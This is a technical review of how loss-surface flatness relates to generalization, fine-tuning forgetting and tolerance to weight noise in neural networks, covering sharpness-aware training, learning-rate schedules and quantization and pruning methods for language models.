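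Sharpness may mostly reflect the learning rate, since higher rates tend to produce flatter solutions. A high rate often helps when a network starts from random weights, but it can damage the features a pretrained network has learned. The flatter of two fine-tuned models may therefore have lost more of those features.

Different measures of sharpness can also favour different solutions. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The coefficients (2, 0) are therefore flatter on average than (1.2, 1.2), with a sharpness of 2 against 2.4, but sharper in the worst case, with 2 against 1.2. Which pair predicts new data better depends on whether the true rule uses one input or both.

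In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attribute the weak results on transformers to how sharpness is measured. Adaptive sharpness stays the same when queries and keys are rescaled, but it changes under attention's other symmetries, which mix the entries of the queries and keys. Da Silva and colleagues therefore define sharpness so that all parameter settings that compute the same function through these symmetries count as one point. Their argument could explain a missing correlation in transformers, but it applies less well to the convolutional networks, where the correlation also did not hold across groups.

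In larger experiments, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that common methods for improving generalization often led to sharper minima. These sharper networks sometimes generalized better and had confidence levels that better matched their accuracy.

There is less evidence for current language models. *TuneAhead* (2026) measures how much Gaussian noise raises the loss after a short trial of fine-tuning, and uses this as one signal of how the full run will turn out. The rise was smaller for data sets on which the model generalized well than for those on which it overfitted. This supports using noise tolerance as a practical warning sign, but the comparison is between data sets, so it doesn't show that the flatter of two models trained on the same data is better. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization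 in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined the link between flatness and generalization for LoRA fine-tuning.

### Flat networks that only memorize

Grokking allows a more direct test of cause and effect. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to generalize. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on an arithmetic task that produces grokking. By their measure, relative flatness, the network stayed sharp while it memorized and became flat as it started to generalize. They then penalized flat solutions during training, which delayed generalization in image classifiers and pretrained language models. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization. The delay is evidence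 that pushing a network towards sharp solutions does harm, but it is weaker evidence that flatness is necessary, because the networks still generalized eventually.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tried the opposite intervention. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers and up to 427,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs as training data. Some runs used sharpness-aware training, which lowers the loss at nearby weight settings where it is high. Others used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and some used both.

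All 180 runs with sharpness-aware training alone memorized the examples and never generalized, although they reached by far the flattest solutions. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99 per cent generalized, and their solutions were considerably sharper. Flatness was therefore not sufficient for generalization, and low curvature by Harwani's main measure, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, was not necessary. Adding sharpness-aware training to weight decay led to generalization in as little as a quarter of the passes through the data. Each step needs about twice the computation, so the total computation falls by at most about half.

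The two papers measure flatness differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Han and colleagues' measure depends on how confident the network is. If we double the output weights of the two-word network, it still answers A, but the measure roughly doubles. If we multiply them by ten instead, the measure falls to about 2 per cent of its original value. A change in confidence during grokking could therefore look like a change in flatness.

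Harwani also constructs two networks by hand to show that a memorizing network can be as flat as one that has learned the rule. Each input is a list of plus and minus signs, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one hidden unit for every training example, while the other has four, one for each combination of the first two signs. With ten signs, 100 examples and his scale factor set to 1, both networks have a Hessian trace of 12. The squared length of the weights is 9,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the other, so weight decay strongly favours the one that generalizes.

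He uses the same construction to explain the speed-up, arguing that sharpness-aware training makes the memorizing solution unstable. This argument is less convincing because the memorizing network spreads its trace evenly over 100 eigenvalues of 0.12, so its largest eigenvalue is as low as it can be for that trace and number of examples. At the same scale, the network that has learned the rule must have a largest eigenvalue at least as high, so sharpness-aware training would destabilize it too.

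### Tolerance is useful either way

How a model's actual weights respond to noise matters to anyone who stores or compresses it, whether or not flatness predicts generalization. The weights (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) compute the same function, but rounding to steps of 0.1 can move a weight by up to 0.05, which can change the output of the first version by half. Bfloat16 rounds in proportion to each weight, so it changes the output of either version by less than 1 per cent. Raw curvature is therefore the right measure of tolerance when the expected noise has a fixed size, and relative measures are right when the noise scales with the weights.

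High tolerance does not make a model good. Harwani's flattest transformers could not add numbers they had not seen. In small networks with seven binary inputs, the flattest function Zhang and colleagues found gave the same answer to every input.

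## Does training make networks more tolerant or less?

Training can make a network more tolerant of small parameter changes or less. Large, noisy steps keep the curvature of the loss low, which makes the network more tolerant. But most training runs end with a period of shrinking steps, during which curvature rises. In several experiments, language models also became more fragile the longer they trained. It is still unclear how much of this fragility comes from the extra data and how much from the small steps at the end.

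### Large steps keep curvature down

Gradient descent changes the weights by the gradient times the learning rate η. Along a direction with curvature λ, a network at distance w from the minimum has a gradient of λw, so one step takes it to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)·w

If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but leaves the network half as far from it. If λ is 25, the factor is −1.5 and every step takes the network further away. The threshold is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

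A network in a valley that is too sharp for its learning rate may still settle in a flatter part of the same valley. For example, suppose a network computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and should output 1 when its input is 1. Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, and the curvature across the valley there is w₁² + w₂². If training starts at (2, 0.55), the nearby minimum has a curvature of about 4.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights settle there. With a learning rate of 0.6, they can settle only where the curvature is below about 3.3, so they jump from one side of the valley to the other, further each time. After about fifteen steps they settle near (1.43, 0.70), where the curvature is about 2.5. A network partway up a valley's walls can lower its loss by moving to where the walls are gentler, as Wei and Schwab argued for training noise.

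In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a network tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. They called this the edge of stability, and Watts and colleagues use it to explain why the learning rate should affect tolerance. The learning rate limits the largest eigenvalue, and cutting the rate to a tenth raises that limit tenfold.

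The limit of exactly 2/η holds for plain gradient descent on the whole training set. Language models usually train on small batches with AdamW, a variant of Adam that rescales the step for each parameter, so their limit is different. The limit also applies only to the largest eigenvalue, while the damage from random noise depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, estimated the trace and the largest eigenvalues for a language model with 160 million parameters as it trained on 100 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the trace stayed stable, and only the largest eigenvalue rose temporarily early in training. When the learning rate fell, all of the 25 largest eigenvalues rose, and the trace climbed abruptly. The model should therefore have become less tolerant of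 small random changes during that phase.

### Uneven noise in the data can raise curvature

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the gradient fluctuates from step to step. Many researchers have assumed that this noise drives networks towards flat regions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that it depends on the data. They start from earlier results that, at a small learning rate, SGD behaves as if it were minimizing

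average loss + (η/4) · average squared length of the batch gradient

Among minima with the same average loss, it therefore prefers the one where the batch gradients are smallest. If the correct answers in the training data contain random errors, these gradients never vanish. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the variance of the errors in each output, and let G₁, G₂ and so on measure how sensitive each output is to the weights (the squared length of its gradient, averaged over the inputs). For squared error and batches of one example, near a minimum,

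trace of the Hessian = G₁ + G₂ + …
gradient fluctuation = s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + …

When every output is equally noisy, the two sums are proportional, and SGD picks the flattest minimum. When one output is much noisier than another, SGD can instead pick a minimum where the noisy output is less sensitive, even if the other is far more sensitive.

When a two-layer linear network copies two inputs to two outputs with equal noise, Xu and colleagues' formula gives G₁ = G₂ = 4 and a trace of 8, the lowest possible. If the errors in the second output are ten times as large, so that s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 100, the preferred solution has G₁ = 15.8 and G₂ = 3.0. This reduces the fluctuation from 404 to 313 but raises the trace to 18.7, so the network computes the same function with more than twice the curvature. In very deep linear networks, the trace rises almost in proportion to the ratio between the two error sizes,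 without limit.

The final curvature in this model does not depend on the starting weights. Curvature therefore rises during training if the network starts out flatter than its final state and falls if it starts out sharper, so the direction of change does not by itself show whether SGD tends toward flat or sharp solutions.

Xu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks, including transformers, and found sharper solutions when they made the noise less even. In a linear network, switching from small batches to the full training set stopped the sharpening. They suggest that language has very uneven noise because words such as "the" are easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. This could explain why transformers sharpen, but they did not test it on a large language model. Their theory assumes small learning rates, so it does not cover training at the edge of stability. They acknowledge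 that a very large learning rate might suppress the sharpening.

### Does longer pretraining make a model fragile?

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise to the weights. They scaled the noise in each group of weights to the spread of that group's starting values, so models of the same size received the same amount of noise regardless of training length. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity.

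Measuring the damage by the rise in perplexity does not exaggerate this pattern. Longer training lowers the starting perplexity, and the same rise from a lower start is a larger increase in loss. For example, a rise from 40 to 43 increases the loss by 0.072, while a rise from 30 to 33 increases it by 0.095.

The unperturbed models kept improving with more training, but the models with noise added to their parameters improved at first and then got worse, so their perplexity followed a U-shaped curve. Early in training, the improvement outweighed the growing sensitivity to noise, but later the sensitivity grew faster. The turning point came earlier with stronger noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

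Springer and colleagues found a similar turning point in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took copies saved at different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was the best of them. Afterwards, it did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on ARC, a set of science questions. This put it at about the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

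These copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. The smaller models don't have this problem because their learning rate fell to zero in every run. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend. They tracked a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters through pretraining and found that its basin gradually widened. They suggest that training a model for longer than usual might therefore protect it during later fine-tuning. Their evidence is much weaker because it comes from one small model and a graph without numerical values.

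Chen and colleagues' main text describes a run with about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the amount of data usually considered optimal for the computation used. If the graph shows that run, it ends near the point where Springer and colleagues' 30-million-parameter models begin, at about 130 tokens per parameter. Both results could be correct if the basin widens early in training and narrows later.

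Both papers also used noise that stayed the same size throughout training, so a network can appear more tolerant because its weights have grown. Weight growth could explain part of the widening, but not Springer and colleagues' result, which goes in the other direction.

The table compares these experiments with two tests by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, who rounded the weights instead of adding noise. SmolLM3 is an open model with 3 billion parameters.

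| Experiment | Tokens per parameter | Change to the weights | Learning rate | Tolerance with longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, 30M models | 130 to 4,300 | Gaussian noise of fixed size | Falls to zero in every run | Falls |
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B | Up to 3,000 | Fine-tuning | Differs between copies | Falls after about 2.5 trillion tokens |
| Chen and colleagues, 127M model | About 160 | Gaussian noise of fixed size | Follows one run | Rises |
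| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, SmolLM3 | Up to 3,700 | Rounding to 3 or 4 bits | Constant, then falls | Roughly steady, then falls with the learning rate |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, 160M model | 75 to 625 | Rounding to 4 bits | Falls at the end of each run | About the same |

### The learning rate or the amount of data?

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues followed six families of open models through training. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. They rounded the weights of hundreds of saved copies to 3 or 4 bits and recorded the percentage rise in loss.

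In SmolLM3, this error rose quickly at the start of training, changed little over roughly 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. The unrounded model's loss fell over that same final period, so lowering the learning rate made the model better but more sensitive to rounding. In the OLMo 2 family, the error rose slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then rose sharply during a short, steep decline at the end.

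A single run cannot fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of data, because the rate is lowest at the end, when the model has seen the most data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and started separate branches from it at several points between 12 and 82 billion tokens. They finished each branch by lowering the learning rate, and did the same at the end of the full 100-billion-token run. The finished models all had similar rounding errors, even though some had seen several times as much data as others.

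Kumar and colleagues concluded that training on more data makes rounding more harmful. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues later reproduced that trend with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along a smooth curve throughout training. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the error from rounding grew more slowly with the amount of data in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

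Cosine schedules may exaggerate the effect of data because longer runs also spend more time at very low learning rates. When a cosine schedule decays to zero, the learning rate is below 2.5 per cent of its peak for the last tenth of the run. That tenth is 0.4 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 12.8 billion tokens in a run of 128 billion. Springer and colleagues gave all their small models the same final learning rate but did not control for the number of tokens trained at very low rates.

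The amount of data may still matter, especially for small models. Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter. Longer training made rounding more harmful even when they lowered the learning rate only in the last tenth of the run. But they tuned the peak learning rate separately for each length, using 0.001 for the shortest run and 0.0003 for the longest. A lower peak can reduce tolerance by itself, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of data either.

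The 160-million-parameter branches and the sudden change in SmolLM3 make the learning rate the better-supported cause. But SmolLM3's developers lowered its learning rate only once, so we can't tell from that run whether lowering it earlier, after less data, would have left the model less fragile. Because these tests measured rounding, they also don't settle whether extra pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune.

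Whichever cause is more important, changing the learning rate can make a model more tolerant with little or no extra computation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave models with similar loss, but the model trained at 0.003 degraded less when they rounded its weights. Rounding moved that model's weights further from their original values but did less damage because the loss surface around them was flatter.

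A higher learning rate at the end of training does not guarantee a more tolerant model, because the whole history of the rate matters. In one comparison, a cosine schedule started from a much higher peak than a constant-then-falling schedule and ended at a lower rate, but it gave both a lower loss and a smaller rounding error.

Watts and colleagues also trained the 60-million-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.003, ten times the best value for the base model. This reduced the damage from rounding and the forgetting during fine-tuning, but made the base model worse. On the same model, lowering the learning rate over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest base loss, while lowering it over only the last 5 per cent, the shortest period they tried, led to the least forgetting.

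Averaging weights can partly replace lowering the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the rate constant for a whole run and averaged the weights of several recent checkpoints. The averaged model was worse at full precision than models whose learning rate fell at the end of training, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits. They also found that raising weight decay reduced rounding errors among models with similar loss, though it had less effect than the learning rate.

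### Training for low curvature on purpose

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, changes each training step to favour regions where nearby weights also have a low loss:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to θ and update the weights using the second gradient.

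For a small ρ, the second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, which is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖. SAM therefore approximately minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. In a sharp valley, the gradient grows quickly as the weights move away from the floor, so the penalty pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

In the two-weight network, for example, the points (2, 0.55) and (2, 0.45) lie on opposite sides of the valley. Ordinary gradients at these points push w₁ in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so on average they lower it by only 0.005 times the learning rate. With ρ = 0.05, SAM lowers it by an average of 0.021 times the learning rate, so it moves about four times as fast towards the flatter, more balanced weights.

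Each SAM step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation. SAM is meant to protect against the worst nearby change, but its single uphill step only approximates that change. Theory suggests that SAM mainly reduces the trace of the Hessian when batches are small, and reduces the largest eigenvalue when each step uses the full training set.

Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW in models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. They defined forgetting as the rise in loss on the original pretraining text. A model can forget less because it has learned less of the new task, so they fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss. The project took over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs.

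Pretraining with SAM instead of AdamW reduced forgetting by up to 80 per cent. Fine-tuning the 60-million-parameter model on program code, after 192 billion tokens of pretraining, raised its loss on the original text by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW. The advantage was smallest for Tülu-3, a set of instructions and answers, possibly because it resembles the pretraining text more closely. SAM also reduced the damage from Gaussian noise. At the largest amounts of pretraining, rounding to 4 bits did two to three times as much damage to AdamW models as to SAM models.

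The loss of SAM's base models was similar to or higher than that of AdamW's, so they might have forgotten less only because they were less fully trained. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing models with the same base loss, and SAM's models still forgot less. SAM's advantage also grew with longer pretraining, as we would expect if it counteracts progressive sensitivity.

Using SAM only in the final stretch of training, while the learning rate falls, takes much less computation than using it throughout. In the 60-million-parameter model, this stretch was a tenth of the run, so SAM added about 10 per cent to the total computation instead of 100 per cent, and it kept much of the benefit.

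In the largest test, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the original recipe. SAM's extra computation was only about 1.2 per cent of the model's total training computation. The base model's average accuracy on ten benchmarks was slightly lower with SAM, at 42.9 per cent compared with 43.2 per cent without it.

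They then fine-tuned both versions and measured how far average accuracy fell on the same benchmarks. SAM reduced the fall by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, by 22 per cent on another mathematics set and by 35 per cent on Tülu-3. It did not help with MusicPile, a music data set, although they claim gains on all four in one passage of the paper.

SAM also reduced the accuracy lost to 4-bit rounding by 40 per cent, from 4.3 points to 2.6. Most of this reduction came from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, on which the rounded SAM model scored 35.2 per cent and the one trained without SAM scored 21.6. Across the other nine benchmarks, the average loss was 1.9 points with SAM and 2.3 without it, a reduction of about 17 per cent. The gain in mathematics could be very useful, but the 40 per cent reduction does not apply to the model's abilities in general.

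### Does lower curvature explain the gains?

Watts and colleagues tested their explanation on the 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on program code. If Δ is the change from fine-tuning, the quadratic approximation splits into two factors:

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · (ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²)

The first factor after the ½ is the squared distance the weights move, and the second is the curvature in the direction they move. SAM gave lower curvature in that direction than AdamW at every amount of pretraining, and higher peak learning rates also lowered it. The curvature rose with longer pretraining under both methods, but more slowly under SAM.

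These measurements suggest that curvature is at least part of the explanation. They are more relevant than the trace because fine-tuning does not move in a random direction. But the quadratic formula becomes less accurate with longer pretraining, and it fits AdamW models less well than SAM models. It is therefore least accurate where SAM helps most, so we cannot use it to calculate how much of the 80 per cent reduction comes from lower curvature.

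Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM works by flattening the loss along the fine-tuning direction, not by shortening the distance moved. Lower curvature alone does not rule out a shorter distance, since both could fall together. The fine-tuning direction also depends on the pretrained model, so the two models are compared along different directions.

Springer, Goyal and Raghunathan worked on both this paper and the overtraining paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

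### Training with noise in the weights

A more direct way to make a network tolerate random noise is to train it with random noise. Chen and colleagues' Gaussian-augmented optimizer, GO, draws separate noise for each training example, adds it to the weights, and computes the gradient at the noisy weights. It then applies the combined gradient to the original weights. By the formula for random noise, this approximately minimizes

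L(θ) + ½σ² tr(H)

so it penalizes the trace directly. GO needs only one gradient per step, so it avoids SAM's doubled computation, although generating the noise takes some extra work.

The two methods move the weights by very different distances. GO used σ = 0.01 on 127 million parameters, a total distance of about 113. Watts and colleagues' SAM runs moved the weights by only 0.05 before computing the second gradient, but in a direction chosen to raise the loss.

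After 300,000 training steps, the base loss was 2.97 with GO and 2.94 with AdamW. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The loss on the original text rose by 0.40 to 3.37 for the GO model and by 0.55 to 3.49 for the AdamW model, so the slightly worse base model was again the better one after fine-tuning.

They also compared several methods in shorter runs of 40,000 steps. One alternative, continuous dropout, multiplies the values inside the network by random factors during training. The table gives each model's loss on the original text when unchanged, with two levels of noise, and after fine-tuning on program code to two distances, measured as the typical change per parameter.

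| Training method | Unchanged | Noise, σ = 0.02 | Noise, σ = 0.035 | Code, 0.0001 | Code, 0.00035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.41 | 5.04 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | about 3.07 | 3.47 | 6.62 | 4.23 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 5.01 | 3.21 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout, strength 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.30 | 3.72 | 3.81 | 7.87 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.52 | 3.30 | 5.18 |

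GO protected best against strong random noise, as we should expect from a method that trains for it. In fine-tuning, SAM with ρ = 1 kept the loss lower when the weights moved a short distance, but GO did better when they moved further. SAM used twice as much computation as GO for the same number of steps.

Chen and colleagues claim that harmless fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, and that reducing one kind of damage reliably reduces the other. Their results contradict the first claim if we compare changes of equal length. Noise with σ = 0.005 raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on general web text raised it to 3.51 even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

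Continuous dropout is a counterexample to the second claim. It tolerated strong noise almost as well as GO did, but after fine-tuning on code over the longer distance, its loss was 7.87, close to AdamW's 8.07. Tolerance to random noise can therefore improve greatly while tolerance to fine-tuning hardly changes.

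## How do quantization and pruning use the tolerance?

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a small set of values, so that each weight takes fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Both save memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller model can also run faster, because a language model that serves one user must read all its weights from memory for every token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Crude versions of both methods rely on the network's tolerance of random noise. Better versions also control which errors are made, which can matter more than how large the errors are.

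### Rounding as noise

Suppose the storable values are a distance D apart. Rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by at most D/2, and if the weights spread evenly across each gap, every error in that range is equally likely. The average squared error is then D²/12, so the typical error is D/√12, or about 0.29·D. If the errors on different weights are also unrelated, rounding acts like random noise with σ = D/√12, and the curvature formula for random noise gives

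expected rise in loss ≈ ½ · (D²/12) · tr(H) = D² · tr(H) / 24

Four bits encode 16 values with 15 gaps between them, while three bits encode 8 values with 7 gaps. Over the same range, going from 4 bits to 3 should therefore multiply the rise in loss by (15/7)², or about 4.6.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B come close to this. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, rounded its weights with several methods and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. With HQQ, which uses evenly spaced values, perplexity rose from 5.61 to 5.94 at 4.25 bits per weight and to 7.32 at 3.25 bits. (The extra quarter of a bit stores the range of the values.) The loss therefore rose by 0.058 and 0.266, a ratio of 4.6. For the other methods that used the same number of bits in every layer, the ratio was between 4.2 and 6.1.

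Malinovskii and colleagues also predict the damage layer by layer:

rise in perplexity ≈ α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + …

Here t is the length of a layer's rounding error divided by the length of its weights, and α is the layer's sensitivity. The method estimates each α by adding Gaussian noise to that layer alone at 15 different strengths. It therefore uses a model's tolerance of random noise to predict its tolerance of rounding. The predictions were close above about 3 bits and failed below that.

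We should expect a failure at low precision because the quadratic formula only covers small changes, and because coarse rounding produces errors that depend on the weights. For example, if the gaps between rounding levels are so wide that most weights round to zero, the error in each of those weights is the weight with its sign reversed.

The formula also doesn't work for methods that deliberately put their errors in directions where the loss curves little. Malinovskii and colleagues state it for any rounding method, but they assume that the loss curves about equally in every direction within a layer, after scaling for the size of the layer's weights. Measured curvature is far less even. Random errors average over all directions, so the unevenness hardly matters for them, but it matters a great deal when a method favors the flat directions.

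### What one large weight does

If the weights in a matrix have a typical size of 0.02 and all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, 4-bit quantization rounds them to values spaced 0.2/15 = 0.0133 apart. The typical rounding error is 0.0133/√12 ≈ 0.004, about a fifth of a typical weight.

Adding a single weight of 1.0 widens the range to ±1, so the gap grows to 0.133 and the values closest to zero become −0.067 and 0.067. Nearly every other weight rounds to one of these two, which preserves little more than its sign. If the weights follow a bell curve, the typical error is about 0.052, more than twice the size of a typical weight. By the quadratic formula, the loss would rise about 180 times as much as before, although the formula no longer applies to errors this large. (With a grid that includes zero, nearly all of these weights would become zero instead.) Restoring the original gap would take 8 bits.

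*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of remedies for extreme values, measures the problem by the ratio of the largest value to the typical one. Doubling this ratio reduces precision by about one bit when the values are close together, and by about 0.8 of a bit at 4 bits. Some schemes also round activations, the numbers that pass between layers, where extreme values are more of a problem.

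Clipping the largest values would narrow the range, but those values often carry signals that the model depends on. Three other remedies are common.

One method is to give each small group of weights, typically 128, its own range, so that a large weight reduces precision only within its group. Storing two 16-bit numbers per group to describe the range adds 32/128 = 0.25 bits per weight. In Malinovskii and colleagues' results, cutting HQQ's storage for ranges to about 0.02 bits per weight, which means much larger groups, raised perplexity from 5.94 to 8.06.

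Another is to keep the few extreme weights at higher precision. This works, but the hardware then has to handle those weights separately, which makes the multiplication slower or more complicated.

The third method is to rotate the weights before rounding them. Take a group of four weights, 1.0, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.02. Adding and subtracting them in four different patterns and halving each result gives 0.51, 0.47, 0.51 and 0.51, so the largest value is about half as big. The model applies the same rotation to the inputs, which leaves the dot product of the weights and inputs unchanged, so without rounding the output would be the same as before. In a group of 128, a weight of 1.0 contributes only 0.088 to each rotated weight, and the range shrinks from ±1 to about ±0.15. A random rotation does this without information about where the large weights are.

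Jokar illustrates the gain with 16 values, one of them an outlier. Rotation raised the ratio of signal to rounding noise from 17.2 to 21.6 decibels, which cut the squared error by almost two-thirds. Engineers can often build the rotation into neighbouring weight matrices in advance, but otherwise the model has to compute it for every token. According to Jokar, the largest 4-bit mixture-of-experts models released in 2025 and 2026 don't rotate their weights. They rely on group ranges, higher precision for sensitive parts and, in some cases, training that accounts for the rounding.

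### Choosing where the errors go

The remedies so far make the errors smaller. Error-compensating methods, of which GPTQ is the best known, let some errors grow so that they cancel in the layer's output. GPTQ runs a sample of text through the model and records the inputs X to each layer. It then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize

‖WX − ŴX‖²

instead of the difference between W and Ŵ. It rounds the weights in order, and after each step it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error.

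Suppose a unit has weights of 0.34 and 0.24, and the storable values are 0.1 apart. Its two inputs have a typical size of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the errors in the weights are e₁ and e₂, the average squared error in the output is e₁² + e₂² + 1.8·e₁e₂.

| Method | Rounded weights | Errors | Length of the change | Squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest value | 0.3 and 0.2 | −0.04 and −0.04 | 0.057 | 0.0061 |
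| Compensated | 0.3 and 0.3 | −0.04 and +0.06 | 0.072 | 0.0009 |

After rounding the first weight down by 0.04, the method raises its target for the second by 0.9 × 0.04, from 0.24 to 0.276, which rounds up to 0.3. The weights move further in total than if each were rounded separately, but the output error is only about a seventh as large. The two inputs usually rise and fall together, so changing both weights in the same direction has a large effect (Hessian curvature 1.9), while opposite changes mostly cancel (curvature 0.1).

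GPTQ measures the curvature of each layer's output error, not of the model's loss. In the two-word network, for example, setting both weights out of h₂ to zero counts as an error in the layer's output but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Its measurements also depend on the sample text, because directions flat on one sample may not be flat on another.

### How few bits are enough?

The table shows the perplexity that Malinovskii and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 5.61 at 16 bits. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and in effect stores them more precisely. Malinovskii and colleagues' own method, HIGGS, rotates the weights so that they follow a bell curve, then rounds them in small groups to values that suit that curve. Its last version also gives more bits to layers that tolerate less noise.

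| Method | Uses sample text | 3.25 bits | About 4 bits | 4.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQQ | No | 7.32 | 8.06 | 5.94 |
| GPTQ | Yes | 7.13 | 6.24 | 5.92 |
| AWQ | Yes | – | 6.23 | 5.91 |
| HIGGS, same bits in every layer | No | 6.64 | 5.98 | 5.87 |
| HIGGS, bits vary by layer | No | 6.39 | 5.91 | 5.83 |

At 4.25 bits the methods hardly differ, and the loss rises by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats (units of the natural logarithm). At 3.25 bits the choice matters much more. HIGGS beats GPTQ there without using any text, so making the errors smaller can help more than controlling their direction. Combining the two approaches also helps. Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.12 at 16 bits, compared with 5.78 at about 3 bits with GPTQ and 5.56 with GPTQ and HIGGS combined.

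At about 2 bits, the combination's perplexity was 8.64. QTIP, a more complex method, did best at 6.82, so even the best method clearly degraded the model.

Small models need more bits per weight than large ones, at least with simple methods. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) rounded the weights of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the nearest value in groups of 128, without using sample text or compensating for rounding errors. On 8,398 multiple-choice questions, the model scored 49.5 per cent at 8 bits, 49.8 at 6 and 36.8 at 4. At 3 bits it scored 24.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

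How many bits a model needs depends on the later stages of its training as well as on the learning rate during pretraining. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each later stage. Training on longer texts reduced the damage from rounding, training on general reasoning greatly increased it, and the stages that turned the model into an assistant reduced it again. A result for a base model therefore may not hold for the chat model built from it.

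### Setting weights to zero

Pruning a weight changes it by its full size, so the smallest weights are the obvious ones to remove. If the weights follow a bell curve, the half closest to zero contributes only 7 per cent of the sum of squared weights. By the same measure, rounding error in the matrix with weights of 0.02 is about 4 per cent at 4 bits and 17 per cent at 3. Removing half the weights should therefore do less harm than rounding all of them to 3 bits.

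*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the smaller half of the weights in each layer of LLaMA-7B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.68 to 17.29. This is probably because a few inputs in a language model are about 100 times as large as the others, so even small weights on those inputs can strongly affect the output.

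The two-word network has the same problem on a small scale. Word B's logit is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0, where 0.3 and 0.4 are the weights on h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. Pruning by magnitude removes the smaller weight, which lowers the logit by 0.6, while removing the larger one would lower it by only 0.4.

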